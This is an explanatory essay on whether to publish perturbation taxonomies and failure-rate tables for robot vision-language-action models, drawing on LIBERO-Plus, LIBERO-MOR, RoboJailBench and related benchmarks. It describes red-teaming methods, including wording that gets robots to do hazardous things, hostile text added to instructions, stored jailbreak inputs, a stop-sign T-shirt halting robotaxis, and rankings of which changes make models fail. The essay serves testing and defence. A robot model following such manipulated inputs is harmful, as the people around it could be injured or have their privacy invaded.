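# Publishing How Robots Fail: The Disclosure Debate in Embodied AI Security

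## The dispute and the terms it uses

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or some other machine. Researchers who test these machines publish lists of changes that make them fail, such as a moved camera, dimmer light or a reworded instruction. Some want to base shared tests for the field on these lists. But people who want a robot to fail can read the lists too, so there is a dispute about how much to disclose, when, and to whom.

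Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested models that steer a simulated robot arm through tabletop tasks, changing one condition at a time. Modest changes, such as moving the external camera, cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. The team put its code and data online with the paper. Another laboratory might have hesitated to do so, because a buyer can learn from the result not to rely on the arm in a workshop where someone may knock the camera, but a saboteur can also learn that knocking it may be enough to make the arm fail.

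People who favour publication argue first that buyers need it. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time with the camera fixed in one position may fail most of the time with it in another, and a hospital or factory cannot tell this from the headline figure. Developers have little reason to advertise the lower figure, so outsiders need a test they can run themselves, and building one requires writing down what it changes. Supporters add that most of these changes happen in ordinary rooms anyway, and that an attacker could think of moving a camera without reading a research paper.

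People who favor withholding the findings are concerned about robots already in use. An attacker could use a published list that ranks changes by how often they cause failure to decide what to try first, skipping trial and error that would have cost money or attracted attention. Owners could not fix the weakness immediately, and perhaps not for months. Some of the people at risk never chose to have a robot near them. Developers could receive the same list privately.

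Researchers currently settle the question of disclosure in a few lines of their ethics statements. *RobustVLA* (2025), which released all its code, stresses in its statement that it introduces no new attack techniques. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) names malicious steering of robot models as a risk of its findings, but still recommends more benchmarks of this kind before anyone deploys the models in critical settings.

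### From camera images to movement

For decades, engineers gave each robot a fixed program and locked it in a cage. Barez (2026) explains in *AI robots can go rogue* that safety standards relied on this arrangement, because an arm can be fenced off if its path can be mapped. A robot that runs on a large, broadly trained AI model works out its movements on the spot, in a room its makers have never seen, so nobody can map its path in advance.

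Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), divides a VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns each image into numerical vectors, roughly one for each patch. A language model of the kind behind chatbots combines these vectors with the instruction ("pick up the red block and place it in the bowl") and, in some systems, with readings from the robot's joints. Finally, an action decoder converts the result into commands, such as a small shift of the gripper. Some decoders produce a short sequence of future actions from a single observation. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the process repeats.

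Roboticists call a model that chooses actions a policy, and write it as a conditional probability:

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here aₜ is the action at time t, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, and l is the instruction. Developers usually train the policy by behaviour cloning. They collect demonstrations, often by having a person steer the robot, and adjust the model to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible given what the cameras recorded.

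This objective rewards the model for matching the demonstrations, regardless of which cues it uses to do so. If the camera stayed in the same place throughout, a policy can do well by associating fixed positions in the image with fixed movements. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) found that policies given no information about the camera's position could take this kind of shortcut by relying on static background cues, and that they failed when those cues changed. Providing the camera's position restored their performance.

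### Changes by accident and changes on purpose

A perturbation is a controlled change to a robot's observations, instructions, starting state or actions, made to test whether the robot still succeeds. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) defines robustness as the extent to which successful behaviour survives the change. A perturbation taxonomy is an ordered list of perturbation types, often with severity levels and measured failure rates. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues had already ranked factors such as lighting and camera placement by the difficulty they cause, and found a consistent order in simulation and on a real robot.

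Natural perturbations arise in ordinary use. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a physical test in which a policy completed 49 of 50 trials under normal conditions, 46 of 50 after the researchers cut the light from about 300 lux to 27, and 11 of 50 with the camera turned by about 13 degrees. An accidental bump could turn a camera that far. Ten trials per task are too few to establish the exact rate, but the drop to 11 is too large to be noise.

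An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses or computes to make the system fail. Barez and his colleagues, for instance, had access only to the text channel of several AI-controlled robots. They got the robots to do hazardous things through their choice of wording, although the same systems readily refused openly malicious commands.

Some cases are borderline. In September 2020, buses in Sydney carried a large picture of the radio host Ben Fordham. EFTM (2020), an Australian technology site, relayed a driver's tweet that Tesla's Autopilot kept stopping the car because it mistook the picture for a pedestrian about to step out. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* repeats a similar story from The Telegraph about actors on a film advert. Both accounts are second-hand, but they describe the same kind of mistake, and nobody in them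 meant to stop a car. Jason Carr did mean to when he stood near the edge of a road in Arizona in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. CarExpert reports that Waymo's driverless taxis came to a complete halt. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), mentions no actual harm, though the summary is machine-written.

The advertisers' posters were natural perturbations and Carr's shirt was an adversarial one because the two differed in intent. If someone who had read about the Sydney buses printed the same photograph and stood it beside a road to make cars brake, it would be an adversarial perturbation, even though the picture and its effect on the car were unchanged. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between safety and security. When a robot fails to detect an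 obstacle by itself, that is a safety failure. When an attacker causes the same error, it is also a security failure, even if the collision is identical.

Taxonomies generally don't distinguish accidental perturbations from deliberate ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), for example, categorizes each perturbation by the part of the task or system it changes. An entry for camera position therefore covers both a camera bumped by accident and one moved by a saboteur, which is much of the reason for the dispute.

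### Weaknesses in the model and flaws in the software

A software flaw is a specific error in code, configuration or access control that an update can remove. For example, a robot might obey any command that arrives over its radio link, whoever sends it. The vendor can fix this with an update that checks the sender.

The arm that fails when the camera is moved has a model weakness, which is a failure learned in training rather than a mistake in the code. Retraining may reduce it, but no simple patch removes it. One robot can easily have both kinds of defect. According to *SoK*, a review by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), robots built on large AI models inherit the insecure communication channels of older robots and add new problems, such as misread goals.

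*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) shows what "reduce" can mean. In simulation, a policy trained with one camera position succeeded 91.1% of the time from that position and 16.8% of the time when the camera was moved. Adding images from moved cameras to the training raised success with moved cameras to 74.7% but lowered success from the original position to 78.7%. A more careful method kept the original performance and reached 87.2% with moved cameras, a large improvement that still left about one attempt in eight failing.

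Protection against deliberate attack is harder to establish. A policy that copes with randomly placed cameras may still fail if an attacker chooses the camera position. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes that modern cryptography often comes with formal security proofs, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

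### What an attacker has, and what a publication adds

White-box access means full access to a model's internals. Black-box access means no access to them, though NIST also uses the term for an attacker who can send inputs and see the outputs. It calls the range in between grey-box. White-box access is a strong assumption, but researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case, much as cryptographers, following Kerckhoffs's principle, assume that the enemy knows the design. With robots, the assumption is often true. Fei and colleagues, for example, tested models whose trained weights anyone can download. A passer-by facing a delivery robot has only black-box access, but can still speak to it or put an object in front of its camera.

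An attack transfers when it is prepared on one model and succeeds against another. Transfer matters because a vendor may keep its model secret while similar models are public. To the extent that attacks transfer, an attacker can prepare one on a public model without access to the secret one.

How dangerous an attack is and how much a publication contributes to it are separate matters. Attacker uplift is the name for the contribution, the amount by which a publication raises an attacker's chance of success above what it would otherwise have been:

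uplift = P(success | published) − P(success | not published)

Uplift is close to zero if a vandal would have thought of turning the camera without reading about it, no matter how bad the crash is. It is large if the attacker would otherwise have needed a robot of the same make and weeks of trials.

There is little direct evidence on what attackers would do without published research, but NIST describes a case from outside robotics. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping or blurring images. This could be a sign that attackers manage without the research literature, but it could also be a warning that a plain list of simple changes is closer to what they would use than a sophisticated algorithm is.

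A laboratory with a finding has three broad choices. Full publication makes the method, the results and usually the code public at once. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Withholding means keeping the finding secret or sharing it only with a few trusted parties. Coordinated disclosure suits the radio link, which one vendor can repair by a set date, but not the moved camera, because Fei and colleagues found that weakness across ten models and variants and nobody could promise them a date for a fix.

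An open evaluation standard is one whose categories, procedure and scoring anyone can read, run and check. Its organisers may still use held-out test items, which they keep from developers so that nobody can train on them. For instance, they could announce that the test moves the camera without revealing the exact positions.

### Why physical machines raise the stakes

When a chatbot fails, the immediate product is text, which somebody can often catch before it does damage. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Li and colleagues add that a safety check that takes too long is useless because the arm has already moved. Errors also grow, because a slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the model bases its next action on that view.

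Manipulating a robot's model does not always lead to injury. Liu and colleagues warn that many attacks that succeed in text have no physical effect, because the robot lacks the skill, cannot reach the object, or its collision limits stop it.

Robots in the same product line commonly run copies of the same model, so a failure found in one is likely to affect the others, just as Carr's T-shirt stopped more than one taxi.

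Repairs may also take longer for robots. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model there. A robot company may have to record new demonstrations, retrain the model, test it again on each type of body, and then install it on machines that are offline or in the middle of a shift. Training a model on attacks, the best-known way of hardening it, is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to NIST. Until the new model is installed, a published failure rate still applies to robots in use.

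Finally, an attacker may only need to stand near the robot. Liu and colleagues observe that an attacker doesn't have to break into a motor controller if the model relies on what the camera captures; the camera can read a printed sign correctly, and the robot can still go wrong by treating the words as an order. Attacking in person is also difficult, since bystanders can see the attacker and the trick has to work from changing angles and distances and in changing light. Half of the 58 attack records in their survey involve cameras and other sensors, but physical tests lag behind digital ones, and nobody yet knows how often such an attack would succeed on a street or a hospital ward.

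## What a published perturbation taxonomy tells its readers

How much a stranger standing beside a robot can gain from the research depends on what the research publishes. A perturbation taxonomy may only list categories, or it may include a download that anyone can run. LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues released in October 2025, includes both, along with a table of failure rates.

### How LIBERO-Plus changes a task

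LIBERO is an older simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The tasks come in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the Long suite holds the tasks with several steps. The best models now succeed in well over 90% of attempts, so the original test no longer separates them. Fei and colleagues kept the tasks and varied the conditions along seven dimensions:

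- Object layout: adding unfamiliar objects from a pool of 416, or shifting and turning the object the arm has to pick up.
- Camera viewpoint: moving the external camera up to twice as far away, swinging it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or tilting it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot starting state: offsetting the arm's joints before the task begins.
- Language: rewriting the instruction with a language model, for instance by adding chatter or describing a plate as a flat surface for food.
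- Lighting: changing the colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- Background: swapping the textures of walls and work surfaces.
- Sensor noise: adding blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass to the image.

Most of these changes are edits to the files that describe the simulated scene. The simulator then runs the episode as usual and checks whether the arm completed the task. The team generated 500 variants per suite for each dimension, 14,000 in all. None of the six earlier benchmarks in their comparison varied sensor noise, and only one varied the robot's starting pose.

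The table gives success rates in percent for four of the ten models and variants. π0 and π0-fast are related models that encode actions differently. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of the open model OpenVLA, and the team also trained a variant without the robot's wrist camera.

| Condition | π0 | π0-fast | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2 | 85.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
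| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 16.8 |
| Starting state | 6.6 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 43.7 |
| Language | 61.0 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 73.0 | 85.8 | 68.2 |
| Background | 78.5 | 67.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Sensor noise | 79.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 72.3 |

π0 loses 78 points when the camera moves and almost 88 when the arm starts from a different pose, but fewer than 15 when the lighting changes. Its close relative π0-fast loses only 19 points to the camera. A reader who knows that "VLAs are weak on camera changes" therefore knows rather little about any particular robot.

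The team also examined why some changes did so little harm. Lighting mattered less for models with a wrist camera, which sees the gripper and the object from close up. When the researchers blacked out the external camera, three such models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. Object layout covered two changes with different effects. Several models, including π0, coped well with extra objects on the table, but success dropped sharply when the target object had moved. The team concludes that the models had partly memorised where things usually are.

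Changes can also lower success more in combination than their separate effects would predict. In a separate experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time with a moved camera and 39.1% with a changed starting state. If the two effects were independent, the success rate with both changes would be roughly 0.573 × 0.391, or about 22%. The measured rate was 19%. That gap is small, but the team found a statistical interaction in 12 of the 15 pairs it tested. A buyer who reads only the single-change figures will somewhat overestimate how well the robot will perform in a room where several things differ at once.

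### Deleting the instruction, and changing it

OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time with rewritten instructions. It might handle paraphrases well, or it might hardly use the instructions at all. To test this, Fei and colleagues gave the model a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the Object suite and dropped significantly only on the Long suite.

They then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction, asking an arm trained to put alphabet soup in a basket to put butter there instead. Success fell almost to zero across the models, and in nearly all the recordings the team examined, the arm still carried out the soup task. A year later, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* described a similar pattern, in which policies repeated the usual grasp even after the researchers had removed the object.

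For a tester, this changes the meaning of the 81.5%, which looked like a strength in the table. Later results show that a model that ignores words can still be misled with them, though a worried owner might find this indifference to words reassuring.

### Five other ways to sort failures

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 perturbation channels by the input they affect, 12 for text and 16 for images. It lists hostile instructions alongside speech-recognition errors, dirty lenses and camera noise. The paper mainly presents a retraining method, and it keeps some channels out of training to test whether the gains carry over to them. Readers can also work out how the models perform without retraining by subtracting the published gains from the published scores.

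Untreated, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.5% of ordinary tasks but less than 2% of tasks with hostile text in the instruction. Harmless descriptions of the room or of irrelevant objects also cut its success rate to about 2%. π0 completed 30% to 69% of tasks with hostile text, depending on the kind, but only 2% to 3% with the harmless descriptions. A taxonomy that listed only deliberate attacks would have missed π0's most serious language problem.

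These figures are hard to explain if language has no effect on the model. Perhaps the meaning of the words has little effect, but the model still fails when the text looks unlike anything in its training data. An empty instruction may disrupt it less than three unexpected sentences do.

Xie and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a physical arm, with ten attempts per condition. It put a carrot in a bowl all ten times with a normal instruction and never when hostile text preceded the instruction. On a task with a cube and a plate, successes fell from eight to one. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance, and the attack required access only to the instruction.

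Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, sort 22 perturbations by where they enter the system: the camera image, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints, the commands sent to the motors, or the surroundings. They ran each at three severities on seven models, 93,800 episodes in total. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of unperturbed episodes and in 40% to 63% of perturbed ones. To compare models with different starting points, the paper divides the second rate by the first:

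retained success = success with perturbation ÷ success without

Covering part of the camera image did the most harm, leaving 32.7% of the original success rate on average. Errors in the reported gripper position came next, leaving 39.1%, and delayed motor commands left 47.7%. Extra objects in the scene did the least harm, leaving 78.0%.

The paper sorts failures this way to help engineers find the faulty component, but the categories also show what access an attacker would need. Anyone in the room may be able to block a camera, while falsifying the robot's joint readings normally requires access to its electronics or software. Two perturbations with the same failure rate can therefore be very different security problems.

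Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the mildest setting, which adds one irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA retained under 2% of their success, while the other five models retained about 60% to 73%. Under motion blur, retained success ranged from 2.3% to 68.6%.

Some of the figures from Chen and colleagues should be read with caution. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded in 97% of ordinary episodes but in no more than 76% at the mildest setting of any of the 22 perturbations. One of those settings was a light image compression that a person would hardly notice. π0.5 scored 75.5% with one extra object on the table and 93% with five. At 200 episodes per setting, that rise is too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a change can occasionally help a robot, which might explain one curve. But a loss of 20 points or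 more at the mildest setting of every perturbation seems more likely to come from some other difference between the ordinary and perturbed runs. If so, the benchmark overstates the effect of mild perturbations.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also classifies changes by when they happen. It has 22 static changes, which are set before the robot starts, and 20 runtime changes, which occur while the robot is working. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Static changes lowered average success by 25 to 42 percentage points, depending on the policy, and runtime changes by 26.5 points on average.

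Some changes do more harm when they happen during a task, and others when they are present from the start. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved the receiving container before the start, and 29.2% when they moved it halfway through. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it came later. Testing only static changes would therefore overestimate how well the policy handles a container moved mid-task and underestimate how well it handles a later camera change. Some combinations of changes also reduced success far more than any single change in them. In one pairing, policies that succeeded about 70% to 99% of the time under each change alone succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time under both.

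The same benchmark includes a follow-up test whose results are more useful to an operator than to a saboteur. Pausing the robot after a runtime change raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested. It lowered the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, by almost 16 points, so an operator would have to check how their own policy responds before making pausing a rule.

All of these lists are organised by what changes, whereas *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is organised by harm. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to accept a request it should refuse, and the benchmark sorts such requests into 18 kinds of consequence. They include colliding with people, crushing or trapping someone, gripping too hard, recording in private, theft and trespassing. The team used a language model to summarise two industrial safety standards, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, into candidate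 categories. Human experts then merged and pruned them, and added others from incident reports, earlier research and Asimov's laws of robotics.

For each category, the researchers wrote five pairs of requests, one harmful and one acceptable in the same scene, such as ramming a fragile object or driving around it. They also added pairs to 500 images from five existing datasets, and integrated four attacks and two defences. The security score is one minus the average success rate of the attacks. A robot that refused every request would score perfectly on security but be useless, so a separate score records how often the model still carries out the acceptable request.

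A list of consequences gives a saboteur almost no help, since someone who wants to trap a person's hand already has that harm in mind. It helps a tester more, because a company that has checked for collisions may not have thought to check whether its robot will upload private audio.

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats an image as the physical product of material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, and groups 16 kinds of visual difficulty under these four headings, from transparent cups to piles of objects. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about a scene but do not move an arm. On edited versions of the same scenes, accuracy for the Qwen3.6 family fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. InternVL3.5 fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%, but this is little evidence of robustness because its accuracy was already so low.

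A taxonomy's headings affect what a reader can look up. Suppose someone holds a hand in front of a robot's camera and the robot then hits a shelf. Chen and colleagues would file this under vision and Wu and colleagues under geometry, while its category in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* would depend on whether the hand was there from the start. Yeke and colleagues have an entry for the collision but not for the hand.

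### Five levels of detail

Headings matter less to the disclosure dispute than the amount of detail beneath them. It helps to distinguish five levels:

1. Category names, such as "camera viewpoint".
2. Parameter ranges, such as a tilt of 2 to 10 degrees.
3. Failure rates for each model.
4. Runnable test cases, and the generators that produce new ones.
5. Optimised attack files, meaning finished images or texts that someone has refined against a model until they work.

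The π0 results show what each level adds.

A tester can use the category names alone as a checklist. A hospital can ask a supplier whether anyone has tested the robot with its camera moved or its arm starting in an unusual position, and can be suspicious if the answer is no. A saboteur learns that researchers thought these conditions worth testing. The camera is an obvious target, so the starting pose may be the only useful hint in the names.

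Parameter ranges let the tester compare the study with a real installation. A few degrees of play in the camera bracket, for example, is within the range Fei and colleagues tested. If the robot works in near darkness, the tester can check whether the lighting tests went that far. The saboteur learns how large a change the researchers considered, but not where in the range π0 fails, or whether it fails there at all.

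The failure rates supply much of the missing information. π0 succeeds 15.8% of the time when the camera has been moved and 6.6% of the time when the arm starts in a different pose. A tester who knows this can buy another model, fix the camera more firmly, or return the arm to a standard position before each task, and has less reason to spend money on better lighting.

A saboteur can read the same rows and leave the lamps alone. The value of this is possible to estimate. Averaged over all seven dimensions, π0 fails 44.1% of the time, so someone who picked a dimension at random would succeed about that often on the first attempt. Someone who had seen the table and chose the camera would succeed 84.2% of the time. By the definition of attacker uplift, the table is then worth:

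84.2% − 44.1% ≈ 40 percentage points

This estimate is generous because it assumes that the saboteur would otherwise have guessed blindly, can make any of the seven changes with equal ease, and faces a robot that behaves like the simulated one. The change with the highest failure rate may also be the least useful to a saboteur, because altering the starting pose requires touching the arm or its controls, whereas a bystander may be able to reach a lamp.

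The rates do not carry over well from one benchmark to another. In the LIBERO-Plus table, OpenVLA-OFT copes with camera changes far better than π0 does. The order is reversed in the camera test of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where π0 succeeded half the time on the Goal suite and OpenVLA-OFT never did. The two benchmarks change the camera in different ways, and the π0 in the newer one was weaker to begin with, at 63.8% under normal conditions. Their results do agree on the starting pose. π0's success rate was 19.2% under static robot-state changes and 7.2% under runtime changes. A tester should trust the starting-pose finding more than the camera finding, and a saboteur who relied on the camera figure might not get the expected failure.

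Runnable cases let readers answer such questions themselves. Fei and colleagues provide 10,030 tasks, having removed those that all or most models solved. A tester can use them to check the published π0 figures, find the angle at which failures begin, try two changes together, and run a company's own model that appears in no published table. The saboteur can do most of this too. Because π0's weights are public, someone who owns no robot and is never seen near one can search for the smallest camera movement that makes the model fail. But the search takes place in a simulated kitchen, and its results may not hold in a real one with a different camera and a retrained model.

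The π0 example does not extend to the fifth level, because LIBERO-Plus contains no optimised attacks. The nearest material comes from Yeke and colleagues, who release their code and data along with stored jailbreak inputs for vision-language models that interpret scenes and commands for robots. The inputs are stored so that teams can compare their defences fairly without rebuilding each attack, but they save a saboteur the same work. Such a file takes less skill to use than anything at the other levels. It is also the narrowest, since it may fail against a different model or after an update.

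### A ranking without code, and code without a ranking

The levels look like a ladder on which each publication climbs to a certain height. Actual releases are less tidy.

For LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues print exact settings for all 22 perturbations and success rates for every model at every severity. They have promised the code, configurations and data but not yet released them. The published success rates already show a saboteur which change to try first. A capable programmer could also rebuild many of the perturbations from the printed settings, since blurring an image or delaying a command takes little work. Publishing the results without the code could still be seen as cautious, because nobody can simply download the tests and run them.

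Withholding the code after publishing the ranking hinders people who want to check the results more than it hinders saboteurs, unless the code contains something that is hard to reproduce. The π0.5 figures are odd, for example, and a tester needs the original programs and episode records to find out whether the extra losses come from the perturbations or from the way the team ran the episodes. An approximate copy would not settle the question.

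Suppose instead that Fei and colleagues had released their tasks and generator but no results. Anyone with enough computing time could run π0 on the tasks and recover the table. For a model with public weights, then, the fourth level includes the third at the cost of some electricity. That cost might deter a casual vandal but would not deter a well-funded group.

When a model's weights are secret, its maker can run the tests and learn where it fails, but an outsider has only the scenes and no model to run them on. Releasing code without a ranking then helps the defender more than almost any other release, unless weaknesses found in a similar public model also apply to the secret one.

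Even a release without a table can reveal part of the ranking. Fei and colleagues grade each task from level 1 to level 5 by how many of four models, including π0, solved it, not by how far the camera moved or how dim the light was. All four models solved the level 1 tasks, and none solved the level 5 tasks. Anyone who receives the graded tasks can therefore see which ones all four models failed, without running an episode. To hold back the ranking, the team would have to remove the grades too, but testers would then lose the quickest way to find the hard cases.

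## The argument for open evaluation standards

Supporters of open evaluation standards give four reasons for publishing test methods. First, buyers and regulators cannot judge a robot's robustness from its maker's claims. Second, results are comparable only if everyone follows the same procedure. Third, outsiders must be able to repeat a test. Fourth, developers fix the problems that tests measure. The first two reasons do not require publication, since a trustworthy private testing house could address them while keeping its methods secret.

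### What a supplier's figure leaves out

*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes a robot model that completed 99.0% of episodes on the original LIBERO benchmark. Without further training, the same model completed 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus. A supplier could truthfully quote only the first figure, leading a buyer to expect one failure in a hundred when the robot might fail more than one time in six.

Buyers could run their own trials instead, but a trial covers only the conditions that happen to arise or that somebody thinks to create. A hospital would learn more about its robot from a month in its own corridors than from any simulated kitchen. If nobody bumped the camera that month, though, the hospital would learn nothing about bumped cameras. Large factories already test new machinery before they accept it, but a small clinic may not be able to afford a trial, and a regulator cannot hold one in every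 building.

This objection defeats the claim that buyers need a public score, but they could still need a public list of things to try. Inspecting the test behind a score also helps them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERO-X* that existing benchmarks often give limited or misleading assessments because their procedures capture real changes in conditions poorly. Buyers can weigh that criticism only if the procedures are public.

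### When two scores measure the same thing

Two scores on the same public benchmark may not be comparable if the models trained on different data. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports 73.1% on LIBERO-Plus for a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, and 82.7% for one that also trained on demonstrations supplied with LIBERO-Plus. Comparing the higher figure with another team's result from a model that had no LIBERO-Plus training would overstate the first model's advantage by almost ten points. *Libra-VLA* (2026) therefore lists the two settings separately, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) marks the rows of models that trained on the benchmark's data.

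Teams also differ in how they choose which version of a model to report. The MemoryVLA++ team evaluated its model every 10,000 training steps, up to 60,000, and reported the best result. The best of six scores tends to slightly overstate performance, because choosing the highest score favors lucky results. *ΔWAM* (2026) evaluates a single version under every condition.

Sample sizes also vary. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran its own models on 15% of LIBERO-Plus, 1,506 tasks with one attempt each, and also lists published scores from the full set. With a sample that size, chance alone can move a score near 80% by about two points in either direction. On a public robot leaderboard hosted by NVIDIA, the third-placed system succeeded in 51.0% of 3,000 attempts and the fourth in 49.2% of 1,200. That gap is about one standard error, so a repeat could easily reverse the order.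 Readers can work this out because the leaderboard publishes the number of attempts.

One reply is that comparison requires everyone to use the same procedure, but the procedure doesn't have to be public. A testing house could run the same confidential test on every robot and publish the scores, which might be easier to compare than the ones above. I think this reply is right about comparison.

What a confidential test lacks is a way for outsiders to find mistakes in the test itself.

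### Mistakes that outsiders found

*Flex-π* (2026) reports that outside users found an error in the released code for the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which builds some instructions incorrectly from task file names. The Flex-π team re-ran models under a corrected procedure. The error could distort the benchmark's language scores in particular.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a smaller problem, conflicting success labels on three of the 10,030 tasks. Scoring all three as successes instead of failures raised the team's total only from 80.01% to 80.04%. The error hardly matters, but outsiders could establish that only because they had the individual results.

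The printed description of the benchmark also differs from the tasks that other teams use. A table by Fei and colleagues divides the benchmark into 2,293 Spatial, 2,576 Object, 2,569 Goal and 2,592 Long tasks. RoboSeed and *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair in Physical AI* (2026) both list 2,402, 2,518, 2,591 and 2,519 for the same suites. Both sets total 10,030, so the overall score is unaffected, but weighting the suites by the printed table gives a slightly different result.

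The people who found these errors were running the benchmark for their own research. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might have caught all of them too, but auditors look when somebody pays them to. Many users with different purposes are also likely to notice more errors than a single auditor working from a checklist.

The argument is weaker for physical robots. A simulated task runs the same way in any laboratory with enough computing power, but a physical test depends on a particular arm, gripper, table and room, which few outsiders can afford to reproduce. For physical tests, publishing the procedure and video of every attempt may be the most that outsiders can reasonably ask for.

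### Four meanings of "open"

People in this debate use "open" in at least four senses. A standard is readable if anyone can get the full text, and free of charge if they can get it without paying. A test is reproducible if an outsider with suitable equipment can run it and get the same result, allowing for chance. A standard is open to participation if people outside the organisation that owns it can help decide what goes into it.

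Anyone can read the 2026 conference version of LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, free of charge, and can download the tasks and run them. Users can also report errors or build their own variants, but the original team decides what the official version contains. LIBERO-MOR is free to read but not yet fully reproducible, because Chen and colleagues have promised its code but not released it.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued new editions of its two parts in 2025, replacing those of 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the installation it works in and includes much of the guidance on robots that share a space with people, which used to be in ISO/TS 15066. Anyone can buy and read the standard, and a laboratory with the right instruments can repeat its measurements, such as how hard an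 arm presses when it touches someone. National standards bodies nominate experts to the committee and comment on drafts. A small hospital could take part through its national body, but would have to find the staff time.

ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. It is meant for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, including walking humanoids. For now, the process is open mainly through participation, because committee members can shape the text but buyers have no finished standard to cite in a contract.

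A company that can afford an industrial robot can afford to buy the ISO 10218 standard, and sales help pay for the drafting. The fee is more of an obstacle for students, journalists and small developers, and these unpaid users are the most likely to come across mistakes. Yeke and colleagues got around part of the problem by using ISO 10218 to build the harm categories of their free benchmark.

A more serious limitation is that ISO 10218 and LIBERO-Plus cover different things. ISO 10218 sets requirements for matters such as stopping, speed and force, which protect people whatever causes a bad movement. A robot could meet those requirements and still fail most of its tasks after someone moved the camera, so buyers need both kinds of test.

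### Whether developers repair what a test measures

Fei and colleagues tried this fix themselves. They replayed recorded movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, producing more than 20,000 new demonstrations. They then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained on all four suites together. The table shows the retrained model's success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent.

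| Condition | In the new training data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Yes | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | Extra objects only | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Language | Yes | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | Yes | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Starting state | No | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| All tasks | | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Retraining removed about five-sixths of the camera failures, and the camera tasks account for half of the rise in the total. This is good evidence that developers can repair a weakness once they can measure it and generate examples of it.

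The new demonstrations contained no altered starting poses, perhaps because a recorded movement that begins from a different pose ends in the wrong place. Success in the starting-state row still rose by 8.6 points, but the model continued to fail about 70% of the time. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by 5 degrees, so the model had practised with views close to those in the test. The camera result of 92.8% may not hold for a camera somewhere quite different.

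Scores have risen a good deal since then. The best model in the original comparison reached 69.6% before any retraining. In 2026, *RoboSeed* reported 80.0% without extra training, *StellaVLA* reported 85.1% without retraining, and *Ontology-Grounded World Models* reported 85.0%. *ΔWAM* reported 87.8%, the best among the methods it compared, though it is unclear whether its training included the LIBERO-Plus demonstrations.

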